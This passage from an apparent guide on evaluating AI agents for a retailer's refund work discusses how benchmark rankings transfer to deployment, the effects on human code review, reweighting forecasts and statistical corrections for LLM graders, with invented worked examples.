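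Developers in the follow-up often worked on something else while an agent was running, so they also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. The retailer will have the same problem, because someone who watches three refund conversations at once spends less time on each than passes between its start and end. The retailer should divide total staff time by the number of refunds completed. It should measure that time rather than ask staff to estimate it, because the developers' own impressions in the first trial were wrong by 39 percentage points.

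A language model's estimates of time savings from agents' transcripts aren't a good substitute. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used this method for seven METR staff and got time savings factors from about 1.5 to 13. Its author treats these as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

### More code and less human review

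*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. By April 2026, developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The paper attributes a gain of about 1.46 times to AI use, after allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month. The exact size of that gain is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use the tools.

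The company's number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, but its number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The company coped mostly by having AI review the code. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than the same developer's other work of similar size.

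The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers may not reverse code that works today but is hard to maintain next year. The company was also a favourable case because it had many new projects and no limit on spending for AI tools. In projects begun before 2022, adopting AI raised output by only about 12%, which was not statistically significant.

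Human review doesn't always fall this much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI use, and the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for most of it.

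In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined whether the gains from AI coding tools extended to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%. New apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps did not increase.

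They explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines output from the stage before with human effort. The key number is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which means that more code is a poor replacement for people's time. To see what this implies, give the two inputs equal weight, an assumption made here only for illustration:

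Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

X is the amount of code, H is human effort, Y is the stage's output, and all three start at 1. Tripling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by about 24%. Even unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

The number of releases measures output imperfectly because each release may now contain more improvements. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for internal use, and new apps may need longer to find users. Still, the retailer could easily create a similar bottleneck. If one supervisor must approve every refund over $200, a faster agent will mainly lengthen the queue of refunds awaiting approval.

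### Why team output can be higher or lower than agent success

A team can do better than its agent because staff can repair failed attempts, give the agent a hint and let it retry, or keep the requests it handles badly for themselves. Benchmarks usually allow none of this, and neither did METR's maintainer study. A team can also do worse than the agent's success rate suggests if checking the work takes longer than doing it, or if tired reviewers approve mistakes.

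A little arithmetic helps the retailer see which is likelier. Let p be the agent's success rate, d the share of its failures that reviewers catch, r the minutes they spend checking each request and c the minutes they need to repair a failure. If reviewers never reject good work, the share of requests that end correctly is p + (1 − p)d, and the staff time per request is r + (1 − p)dc. Suppose the agent gets 73% of refunds right, a repair takes 10 minutes, and a person working without the agent needs 8 minutes per refund. The other figures are also invented:

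| How staff check the agent's work | Minutes per check | Failures caught | Refunds correct in the end | Staff minutes per refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glance and approve | 0.5 | 30% | 81% | 1.3 |
| Check the order and the amount | 2 | 80% | 95% | 4.2 |
| Reread everything | 6 | 95% | 99% | 8.6 |

The same agent saves nearly half the staff's time when they use the moderate check, but adds to their time when they use the thorough one. The quick glance takes the least time, but 19 of every 100 refunds would still be wrong. If the number of requests doubles while the number of reviewers stays the same, staff may slip from the moderate check to the glance without anyone deciding they should. The retailer can detect this by planting a few known errors among the cases staff review and tracking how many they catch.

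Handovers also affect the result, because staff have to finish each request the agent transfers. If the agent passes on the order number, the photographs and the reason for the transfer, the remaining work might take five minutes. If the customer has to start again, it will take the full eight minutes, and the customer will already be annoyed.

An agent with a lower score can therefore be the better purchase. Suppose agent A gets 73 of 100 refunds right and 27 wrong, while agent B gets 70 right and 5 wrong and hands the 25 uncertain cases to staff. If nobody reviews the results, B makes 22 fewer errors than A and adds about two hours of staff work (25 handovers at five minutes each). A benchmark that counts every needless handover as a failure would still rank B below A.

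## Decide whether the ranking of agents carries over

Differences in grading, requests, tools and users can each change an agent's success rate by several points or more. A retailer that only wants the best of five agents may not mind, as long as the same agent still ranks first. This sometimes happens, as it did in *RealSWE*.

### Why an order can survive a large fall in scores

The most striking evidence comes from image classification. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as different as they could make it from ImageNet, the benchmark behind much of the progress in image recognition in the 2010s, keeping only its size of 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each. People had checked ImageNet's labels, but they matched images from a web crawl to classes by caption, so the new dataset's labels were much less accurate.

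They then trained nine well-known image classifier designs from scratch on the new images. Because they already knew the ImageNet order, they limited tuning in advance so they couldn't keep adjusting until that order appeared. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in the same order. Each design's improvement over the oldest, AlexNet, was also almost the same on both datasets.

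A simple model shows how this can happen. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the score of model m on benchmark b as

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability on that benchmark. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. With α = 1, two models with capabilities of 2.5 and 2.0 score 82% and 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 1. On a benchmark of difficulty 2.5, they score 50% and 38%. Both scores fall, but the order can't change because it depends only on C.

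The ranking of agents can change if a model has particular strengths that a single number doesn't capture. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than the formula predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A retailer whose customers send photographs of damaged goods should therefore be wary of a ranking from a text-only test.

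The *ImageNot* result is also less relevant to agents than it first appears. Salaudeen and Hardt trained all nine designs on the new dataset, so each was equally prepared for it. A retailer buys agents that developers have already trained on unknown data, which may include practice for the benchmark. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, compares this to an exam in which the weaker student has crammed harder. Researchers can correct for it by training every model on the same task-specific data before the test, but a retailer choosing among finished products usually can't.

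The nine designs also spanned about a decade of progress, so many of the gaps between their scores were large. Designs with similar scores change places more easily. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), which rebuilt ImageNet's test images, nine of the top 13 classifiers changed rank on one version of the new test, though none moved more than one place. The top two, which had both scored 96.2% on the original test, swapped places.

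### A high rank correlation can hide the wrong winner

Spearman's ρ measures how far two rankings agree. If there are no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. It equals 1 if the rankings are identical, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose the retailer could measure five agents both on the benchmark and in its own shop, with these invented results:

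| Agent | Benchmark score | Benchmark rank | Success in the shop | Rank in the shop | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 1 | 70% | 2 | 1 |
| B | 83% | 2 | 76% | 1 | 1 |
| C | 78% | 3 | 64% | 3 | 0 |
| D | 68% | 4 | 50% | 5 | 1 |
| E | 64% | 5 | 53% | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8. A retailer that bought the benchmark's winner would have the wrong agent, even though most people would call 0.8 a strong correlation. Only three local orders of five agents give a ρ of exactly 0.8, and the benchmark's winner comes first in just one of them.

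The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between agents. If this retailer buys A instead of B, it gets six fewer refunds right in every 100. If B had succeeded 71% of the time in the shop, the difference would be only one in every 100, and ρ would still be 0.8.

### Benchmarks mostly agree with one another

Epoch AI calculated ρ for pairs of benchmarks with at least five models in common and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model that does well at mathematics therefore tends to do well at coding too.

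A related analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, looked for the fewest underlying components that could account for the scores. The largest component accounted for about half of the variance, and every benchmark contributed to it in the same direction, so Epoch AI interprets it as general capability. A second, much weaker component separated models that were good at agentic tasks from those that were good at vision and advanced mathematics, and Claude models had the five highest values on it.

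In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) used the same regularity to predict missing scores. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23.3% of the table. Given a model's scores on five well-chosen benchmarks, their method predicted its other published scores with a median error of 3.93 percentage points. When they tested the method on 27 newly released models, using only data from before each release, the median error was 4.83 points.

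They report that two factors explain over 90% of the variation among models. This is limited evidence, because they could measure it only on small blocks of the table with no missing scores, such as 42 models on four benchmarks or six models on 13. But their predictions are good evidence that public benchmarks overlap heavily, so a model's lead on 19 benchmarks in a release announcement gives a buyer far fewer than 19 independent reasons to choose it.

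### Close rivals are harder to put in order

Correlations like these depend on which models the researchers include. Epoch AI cites METR's time-horizon benchmark, which has results from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test will rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

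A little algebra shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an agent's score on each benchmark is its general ability plus a part specific to that benchmark, and the specific parts are unrelated to one another. The ordinary correlation between two such benchmarks, which is usually close to Spearman's ρ, is

r = V/(V + S)

where V is the variance of general ability among the agents and S is the variance of the specific part. In a sample spanning many years, ability might have twice the standard deviation of the specific part. Then V = 4S and r = 0.8. Among a few current rivals, ability might have only half the standard deviation of the specific part, which gives V = S/4 and r = 0.2. Nothing about the benchmarks has changed between the two cases.

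Buyers usually choose among current rivals. Ho and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other in capability, while the frontier was advancing by 0.55 units a year. By their formula, a gap of 0.2 amounts to at most five percentage points on a benchmark with α = 1. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that their predicted scores put 92.1% of pairs of models in the right order, but they allowed a five-point margin on the true scores, so their result is little help in choosing between two leading models.

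Even when benchmarks rank agents similarly, that ranking may not hold in deployment. Public benchmarks tend to have fixed tasks, automatic grading and simulated or simplified environments, and developers work hard to do well on them. An agent that is unusually good under those conditions will rise in many benchmark rankings together and may still do no better with real customers. Correlations between benchmarks can't reveal this because all the benchmarks share the problem.

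How much this matters depends partly on why general capability shows up in the scores. In what Epoch AI calls a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it helps with everything. In a "contingent" world, developers improve many unrelated abilities at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both, but in the contingent world a ranking would carry over only to the kinds of work that developers had prepared their models for, so it might not hold for a retailer with unusual refund rules. Epoch AI sees the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent view. It suggests testing models on something unusual that they could not have seen in training, which is close to what a retailer does when it tries agents on its own private requests.

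### Where rankings changed

Agents may be less consistent across benchmarks than Epoch AI's median suggests. *Exgentic*, a 2026 project by Bandel and colleagues, combined five agent architectures with five models and ran them on six very different benchmarks without adapting the agents to each one, as Rodionov describes. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rank correlations between benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. A buyer could drop the weakest agents fairly safely if the correlation were 0.85, but at 0.32 the ranking on one benchmark would be a poor guide even to the ranking on another.

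*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports a more dramatic result from an industrial maintenance competition, whose organisers moved teams' agents from one set of tasks to another. The agents answered questions about equipment such as chillers, for example which faults a temperature sensor could detect. Teams could change only how the agent planned its work in the planning track, and only how it carried out a plan in the execution track. All teams used the same model, Llama-3-70B.

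Teams could see their scores on 11 development tasks, but not the tasks themselves. The organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 new tasks. Although 149 teams registered, far fewer produced entries that could be compared:

| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries compared | 20 | 13 |
| Average score on the development tasks | 54.03% | 54.55% |
| Average score on the new tasks | 42.73% | 53.15% |
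| Spearman's ρ between the two rankings | 0.69 | -0.13 |
| Largest change in rank | 8 places | 9 places |

In the execution track, the average score hardly changed but the order of the agents disappeared, which is the opposite of the result in *ImageNot*. A buyer therefore can't infer a stable ranking from a stable success rate.

The evidence from the execution track is too thin to support the conclusion of Patel, Shyalika and colleagues that development scores did not predict performance on the new tasks. Each task was worth about nine percentage points, so the leader's decline from 72.73% to 45.45% was a drop from eight tasks to five. The 13 entries had only five distinct development scores, so many were tied. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues give the correlation between the two sets of scores a 95% interval of roughly -0.64 to +0.45 and treat the result as only suggestive.

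Chance could easily have hidden a real order among the teams. A score based on 11 tasks can have a standard error of up to about 15 points. If the teams' true success rates had a standard deviation of five points, even a perfectly stable order could produce an observed correlation as low as 0.1. A spread that small seems plausible here, since all the teams used the same model and could change only part of the software.

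The planning result is more informative and supports using a ranking as a rough filter. Its correlation of 0.69 is well above zero, but entries at or just below the top development score ranged from 45.45% to 63.64% on the new tasks. One of the entries tied for first had made only cosmetic changes to the organisers' starter code. A buyer who treated the tied leaders as equally good could have picked one that scored up to two tasks lower, out of 11, than another.

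The change in tasks was also mild. Most of the new tasks were variations on the originals, although the organisers describe them as covering unseen types of equipment. For example, one development task was to retrieve the metadata of Chiller 6, and its counterpart was to retrieve the metadata of Chiller 3. The tasks in a real deployment could easily differ more.

Even with the same results, the winner depended on how the organisers combined the scores. The official ranking gave execution 60% of the weight and planning 40%, and the top two teams finished 0.227 points apart. Equal weights would have reversed their order. The organisers tried 80 combinations of weights and scaling, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them. A retailer that relies on an overall leaderboard should therefore check how the agents rank on the part of the evaluation closest to its own work.

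### Ranking agents by how well their results transfer

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues argue that leaderboards should reward results that carry over to other tasks. They call this predictive validity and define it as the correlation between the ranking of agents on the original tasks and their ranking on different ones. This definition is narrower than the term's usual meaning, because the second ranking also comes from a test rather than from deployment.

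They propose three ways to obtain the second ranking, each a bigger change than the last:

- **Held-out tasks.** Split a benchmark at random and compare the rankings on the two parts.
- **A different subset.** Rank the agents on some kinds of equipment, such as chillers, and test them on another, such as hydraulic pumps.
- **Altered requests.** Reword the tasks, rename equipment, shift dates or add irrelevant details.

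A correlation describes a whole set of agents, so it can't by itself say which agent should come first. The proposal therefore includes a score for each agent:

PV = αȲ − βσ − γIQR

Ȳ is the agent's average result, σ is how much its rank varies across the three tests, and IQR is the spread of its results across tasks (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles). The weights α, β and γ are still undecided. An agent that does well on average would lose points if its rank or results varied a lot. This is reasonable for a buyer who doesn't know what the deployment will be like, but a buyer who does know would probably do better to test the agent under those conditions.

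The proposal's authors commit to calling their position refuted if a controlled experiment fails to meet these conditions:

- The correlation between the original and new rankings is below 0.85 in at least two of the three tests.
- Agents from the original top three drop out of the top five in at least 10% of random splits.
- Agents with higher average scores tend to have less stable results, with a correlation above 0.2.
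- The proposed ranking and the ordinary one have noticeably different top tens, with an overlap below 0.85 (the number of agents on both lists divided by the number on either).

They are right to name thresholds in advance, but some are too easy to meet. On a small benchmark, chance alone can push a correlation below 0.85. Replacing one agent in the top ten gives an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82, which meets the last condition. An experiment could therefore satisfy both conditions even if the ordinary ranking were a good guide to deployment.

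They haven't yet run that experiment, and they acknowledge that they have no data connecting their rankings to outcomes in real use, such as how often operators override an agent. Much of their supporting evidence is about changes in scores rather than rankings. In one study they cite, the pass rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when requests were vague, as an operator's might be. A retailer should take that drop seriously, but it doesn't show whether a rival agent would have done better.

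### Why more tasks may not settle the order

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing agents on more tasks often reduces the uncertainty in a ranking less than one would expect. Its main data are 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 harnesses at tasks from nine benchmarks, including the airline part of τ-bench.

They estimate the reliability of each ranking, meaning the share of the differences between measured results that would persist under new but similar conditions. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems, each a particular model in a particular harness, and between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models alone.

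Their formula for models explains the difference. With t tasks and h harnesses, reliability is

R = V/(V + T/t + H/h + E/(th))

V is the variance due to lasting differences between models. T reflects how much models differ in which tasks suit them, H reflects how much they differ in which harnesses suit them, and E covers everything else. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and E/(th) towards zero but doesn't change H/h. Suppose H is as large as V and the benchmark uses two harnesses. Reliability then can't exceed 1/(1 + ½), or 0.67, however many tasks the benchmark adds. With eight harnesses, the limit would be 0.89.

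Most of the nine benchmarks had results from only two harnesses, and none had more than three. Hardy and colleagues estimate that adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, and on Online-Mind2Web from 0.148 to 0.153. They also estimated how closely two harnesses would agree on the ranking of the same models. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, both with wide intervals.

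Which figure matters to the retailer depends on what it is buying. If a vendor sells exactly the system on the leaderboard, the ranking would probably be similar on more tasks of the same kind. If the retailer buys only the model and runs it in its own harness, the ranking could be much less reliable. Neither figure measures how the agents would rank in the shop, and Hardy and colleagues caution that new tasks resembling the benchmark's may not represent real use.

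Using several benchmarks can help more than adding tasks to one. For ranking models across varied agentic work, Hardy and colleagues project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Their combined estimate of each model's ability also matched the rankings on four other benchmarks better than a plain average of scores, although each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models. For many pairs of models ranked next to each other, either order was still almost equally likely.

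A broad ranking is most useful to a buyer who needs an agent for many kinds of work, but the retailer has only one kind. An agent that is mediocre overall but unusually good at returns would rank lower in a pooled ranking because of tasks the retailer doesn't need done. The retailer should therefore use several benchmarks to spot generally weak agents, but give more weight to the benchmarks closest to its own queue.

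### Shortlist first, then choose

A generic ranking is good enough for a shortlist if the retailer drops only the agents that are clearly behind. Liu and Han found that switching models changed the outcome on a median of 26% of tasks. If two agents' outcomes differ on that share of the 115 retail tasks, the gap between their scores has a standard error of √(0.26/115), or 4.8 points, and a 95% margin of about nine points. That margin allows for chance but not for the retailer's different tools and customers, so as a rough rule the retailer might keep every agent within 10 to 15 points of the leader. In the invented example, it would keep A, B and C, which include the best agent for the shop.

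The shortlist needs to be wider if the benchmark leaves out much of the work, or if the test's harness makes decisions that the retailer would leave to the model, as in the original version of ComtradeBench.

The generic ranking is enough for a final choice only under stricter conditions. The leader should be ahead by more than that 10 to 15 points on at least two benchmarks that resemble the retailer's work, and it should still be ahead after regrading by the retailer's own standard. The retailer should also be buying the same model and harness that were benchmarked. These conditions will rarely all hold among current rivals, so the retailer should normally try the shortlisted agents on its own requests.

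The exception is when a wrong choice would cost less than the trial. Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts needed 10.8 minutes per attempt, and at that rate, grading three agents on 100 requests each takes 54 hours. If outcomes for A and B differ on 26% of requests and B is truly six points better, B will come out ahead of A in about 88% of such trials. A shop with 10,000 refunds a month would then avoid 600 failures a month by buying B instead of A. If each failure takes ten minutes to repair, that saves 100 hours a month, so the shop recovers the time spent on grading in a little over two weeks. A shop with 100 refunds a month would save one hour a month and need more than four years to recover that time, so it might as well buy the benchmark's winner unless mistakes are unusually expensive.

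## Estimate local performance from generic scores and a small local sample

A retailer that has chosen an agent needs to know the agent's success rate, not its rank, to decide how many staff to keep on refunds. It can make a first estimate by adjusting the generic score for its own mix of requests, without running the agent. It can then try the agent on a small sample of real requests to see how far off that estimate is.

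Take a new invented case, with rounder numbers than before. The retailer has labelled its requests and the benchmark's tasks by the same rules, and has regraded the benchmark attempts by its own standard:

| Kind of request | Agent's success on the benchmark | Share of the benchmark | Share of the shop's requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| Multi-step | 70% | 35% | 30% |
| Exceptional | 40% | 15% | 50% |

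Overall, the agent succeeds on 0.50 × 90% + 0.35 × 70% + 0.15 × 40% = 75.5% of the benchmark. To forecast its success in the shop, the retailer keeps the success rates and changes the shares:

forecast = Σ wᵢrᵢ = 0.20 × 90% + 0.30 × 70% + 0.50 × 40% = 59%

Here wᵢ is the share of the shop's requests that are of kind i, and rᵢ is the agent's benchmark success rate on that kind. The forecast is lower than the agent's overall benchmark score only because the shop gets far more of the kind of request the agent usually fails. The success rate for each kind stays the same.

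Reweighting makes the estimate less precise because it can put a lot of weight on a few tasks. If 17 of the benchmark's 115 tasks are exceptional and carry half of the forecast's weight, the 95% margin of error grows from about 7 points for the benchmark score to about 12.5 points for the forecast.

### When reweighting is valid

The calculation works only if the benchmark includes every kind of request the shop receives, and the agent succeeds at the same rate on each kind in the shop as on the benchmark.

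In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) give a general account of when such a calculation works. They call a result transportable if researchers can compute it for a new population from experiments on the old one and observations of the new one. In their main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond equally well in both cities, the researchers can average the Los Angeles effects for each age, weighting each by the share of New Yorkers that age. The retailer's formula does the same with kinds of request instead of ages.

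Demographers have made such adjustments for over a century. Pearl and Bareinboim showed how to state the assumptions behind them. They draw a diagram of what causes what, then mark each part where the two populations might differ. Reweighting by age is valid if the cities differ in their age distributions but not in how people of a given age respond. For the retailer, a difference in the mix of requests is harmless because the formula corrects for it. If the shop's order system also times out more often, or its customers give less information, success itself must be marked too, and the formula no longer holds. If every part might differ, no results can be carried over from one population to the other.

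Their other examples show how a badly chosen label can make the calculation wrong. Suppose the Los Angeles researchers didn't record age and used language proficiency instead. If New Yorkers become proficient at a younger age, people with the same proficiency will have different ages in the two cities, and reweighting by proficiency will give the wrong answer. A retailer could make the same mistake by sorting requests by length. Short messages on the benchmark may be simple requests, but the shop's may be short because customers left out the order number.

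A label can also fail because the treatment affects it, as when a drug changes a biological marker in the patients who take it. The number of messages in a conversation has this problem because it depends partly on the agent. The retailer should use only labels it could apply before the agent replies.

The retailer can't determine from data on the mix alone whether its labels are good. Pearl and Bareinboim show that two different causal explanations can fit the same data and still require different formulas. The retailer has to know how the two settings work, or test the agent locally.

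If the second condition fails, the retailer can only forecast a range. Suppose 20% of the shop's requests are lost-parcel claims that it had counted as exceptional. The other requests contribute 18 + 21 + 12 = 51 points, so the forecast is 51% to 71%.

There is also good reason to doubt that success rates within a kind stay the same. In *RealSWE*, agents fixed 9.1 percentage points fewer of the same bugs when the requests contained only as much information as real developers give. Changes that shouldn't matter can also affect a model. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) gave five models seven standard economic games, such as dividing money with a stranger, and varied the story around each game without changing its payoffs. They fitted a description of a model's behaviour to some versions of a game, and it often predicted the model's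 choices in another version less well than a description fitted directly to that version. The reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, was more consistent than the others. This study is weaker evidence for the retailer than *RealSWE*, because the models were small or old by current standards and a change in choices does not necessarily lower the success rate.

### Split the gap between the benchmark and the shop

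Suppose the retailer now tries the agent on its own requests, and the agent succeeds on 85% of the simple ones, 55% of the multi-step ones and 25% of the exceptional ones. Weighting these rates by the retailer's mix of requests gives an overall success rate of 0.20 × 85% + 0.30 × 55% + 0.50 × 25% = 46%.

The local success rate is 29.5 points below the benchmark score. The different mix of requests accounts for 16.5 points (75.5% to 59%), and the agent's lower success on each kind of request accounts for the other 13 (59% to 46%). Of those 13 points, simple requests contribute 1, multi-step requests 4.5 and exceptional requests 7.5.

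The split depends somewhat on the order of the calculation. If the retailer changes the success rates before the mix, it attributes 10 points to behaviour instead of 13, and 19.5 to the mix. The behaviour figure is smaller because the agent's behaviour changed most on multi-step and exceptional requests, and the benchmark has relatively few exceptional ones. The 13-point figure is more useful here because it is the error the retailer would have made by relying on the reweighted forecast.

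The two parts of the gap need different responses. Better tools or a clearer request form might recover some of the 13 points. They wouldn't make the shop's requests simpler, but the retailer can choose which requests to give the agent. If staff keep all the exceptional ones, the agent will handle the other half of the queue and succeed on 67% of those requests.

Before spending money on better tools, the retailer should check that the 13-point difference isn't just noise. If the local rates come from 200 requests, the difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, mostly because the benchmark has only 17 exceptional tasks. So the retailer can't be sure that the agent's behaviour changed. It can be more confident in the 46%, which doesn't depend on the benchmark.

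A reweighted forecast adds little once local requests are available. Even if both conditions hold, its 12.5-point margin is no better than the retailer would get from about 60 random local cases. People could grade those cases in about 11 hours at 10.8 minutes each, the time Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts needed per attempt. If success rates differ between the two settings, averaging the forecast with the local result would pull a sound estimate towards a wrong one. The forecast is most useful earlier, when the retailer is deciding whether to try the agent locally.

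### Correct a cheap grader with a few human checks

A larger local sample would give a more precise estimate, but people would need 360 hours to grade 2,000 conversations at that rate. A language model can grade them much more cheaply, though it will make mistakes. The retailer can have people check a small number of the model's grades to estimate those mistakes and correct for them.

Say the cheap grader passes 58% of 2,000 local conversations. People check another 200, which the retailer has drawn at random from the same queue. On these, the grader passes 60% and people pass 48%, so the grader is too generous by 12 points. The corrected estimate is

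58% − (60% − 48%) = 46%

Survey statisticians have long used this kind of correction. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended it to many other statistics and gave the method its current name. Its 95% margin for a success rate is

1.96 × √(e²/n + g²/N)

where n is the number of checked conversations, N is the number of unchecked ones, g² is the variance of the grader's verdicts and e² is the variance of its errors. An error counts as 1 for a false pass, −1 for a false failure and 0 when the grader agrees with people. If the 200 checks turned up 30 false passes and 6 false failures, e² is 0.166 and g² is 0.244, which gives a margin of 6.0 points. The human verdicts alone would give 48% with a margin of 6.9 points. The 2,000 cheap verdicts have therefore added about as much information as 60 more human checks.

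That gain is modest, and a worse grader would turn it into a loss. With 50 false passes and 26 false failures, the grader would still be too generous by 12 points, but the margin would be 8.7 points, wider than if the retailer had ignored the grader. A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids this by giving the grader a weight λ:

estimate = 48% + λ(58% − 60%)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original correction, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human verdicts. The best weight depends on how closely the grader's verdicts track the human ones. For the grader with 30 false passes, it is about 0.61, which gives an estimate of 46.8% with a margin of 5.4 points. This is about as precise as an estimate from 330 human checks alone, though it uses only 200. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for pass/fail verdicts in large samples, using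 the best weight gives the most precise estimate that the standard approaches can achieve from the same data.

An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator from medical testing, starts from the grader's two error rates. The grader passes 93.75% of the conversations that people pass (call this q₁) and fails 71.2% of those that people fail (q₀), so

estimate = (0.58 + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1) = 45%

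The division magnifies any error in q₀ and q₁, and the margin here is about 8.6 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that, in large samples, this method is less precise than prediction-powered inference unless the grader is perfect.

### What the corrections achieved in published tests

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on real scientific data with known answers. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, for example, they needed 189 human labels with the method and 449 without it. Across six such problems, the method reduced the number of labels needed by about 15% to 60%. When they treated the predictions as correct, the interval missed the true value in every application. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) separately confirmed that the method's intervals are valid, and found that an earlier correction is reliable only under very strong assumptions.

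The savings are smaller when the grader is poor. Chen, Lu and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. They compared Claude Opus 4 with three rivals, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders and a random 10% of the human votes to check them. In three of the six combinations of rival and grader, the 90% intervals from the raw grader never contained the true win rate in 1,000 trials. Intervals from the tuned correction contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. But the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given intervals about 24 to 26 points wide by the usual formula, so the graders seem to have added nothing.

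A buyer can tell from the checked cases whether a grader is worth using. As a rule of thumb, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between the grader's scores and people's, and advises against using a grader below 0.2. At 0.4, each human label used with the grader is worth about 1.5 human labels without it. The grader in the invented example has a squared correlation of 0.44.

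The correction is still needed when a grader agrees well with people. The invented grader agrees with people on 82% of conversations, a kappa of 0.64, which researchers conventionally call substantial. It overstates the success rate by 12 points because most of its errors are failures marked as successes. Arawjo found in simulations that, for ratings on a five-point scale, the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist was highest when agreement was around 0.8 to 0.9. For pass/fail verdicts, the risk fell as agreement rose but didn't disappear.

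Prediction-powered inference works even if the grader is inaccurate, as long as the checked cases represent the unchecked ones. The retailer shouldn't use the same 200 checked conversations both to improve the grader's instructions and to calculate the correction, because the grader will look better on those conversations than on the rest. The method treats the human verdicts as correct, so it can't correct for reviewers who misread the refund policy.

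### When the checked cases are not a random sample

Suppose staff check whichever conversations are quickest to read, so that 60% of the checked cases are simple, 30% are multi-step and 10% are exceptional. The grader scores simple requests 5 points too high, multi-step ones 10 points too high and exceptional ones 16 points too high. Its average error is 12 points across the shop's mix of requests but only 7.6 points in the checked cases, so the retailer would subtract too little and report 50.4% instead of 46%.

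It can fix this by weighting each checked case. The weight is that kind of case's share of the shop's conversations divided by its share of the checks. A simple case then counts for a third, a multi-step case for one and an exceptional case for five. This brings the correction back to 12 points, but two-thirds of that now depends on 20 exceptional conversations.

A doubly robust estimator generalises this repair:

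estimate = average prediction for the shop + average of weight × (human verdict − prediction) over the checked cases

The prediction can be the grader's verdict or the output of a model that uses the verdict along with other information. The second term is close to zero, whatever the weights, if the predictions are right on average for every kind of request. If the weights are right, it cancels the errors in the predictions. The estimate is therefore sound if either the predictions or the weights are right, which gives the method its name.

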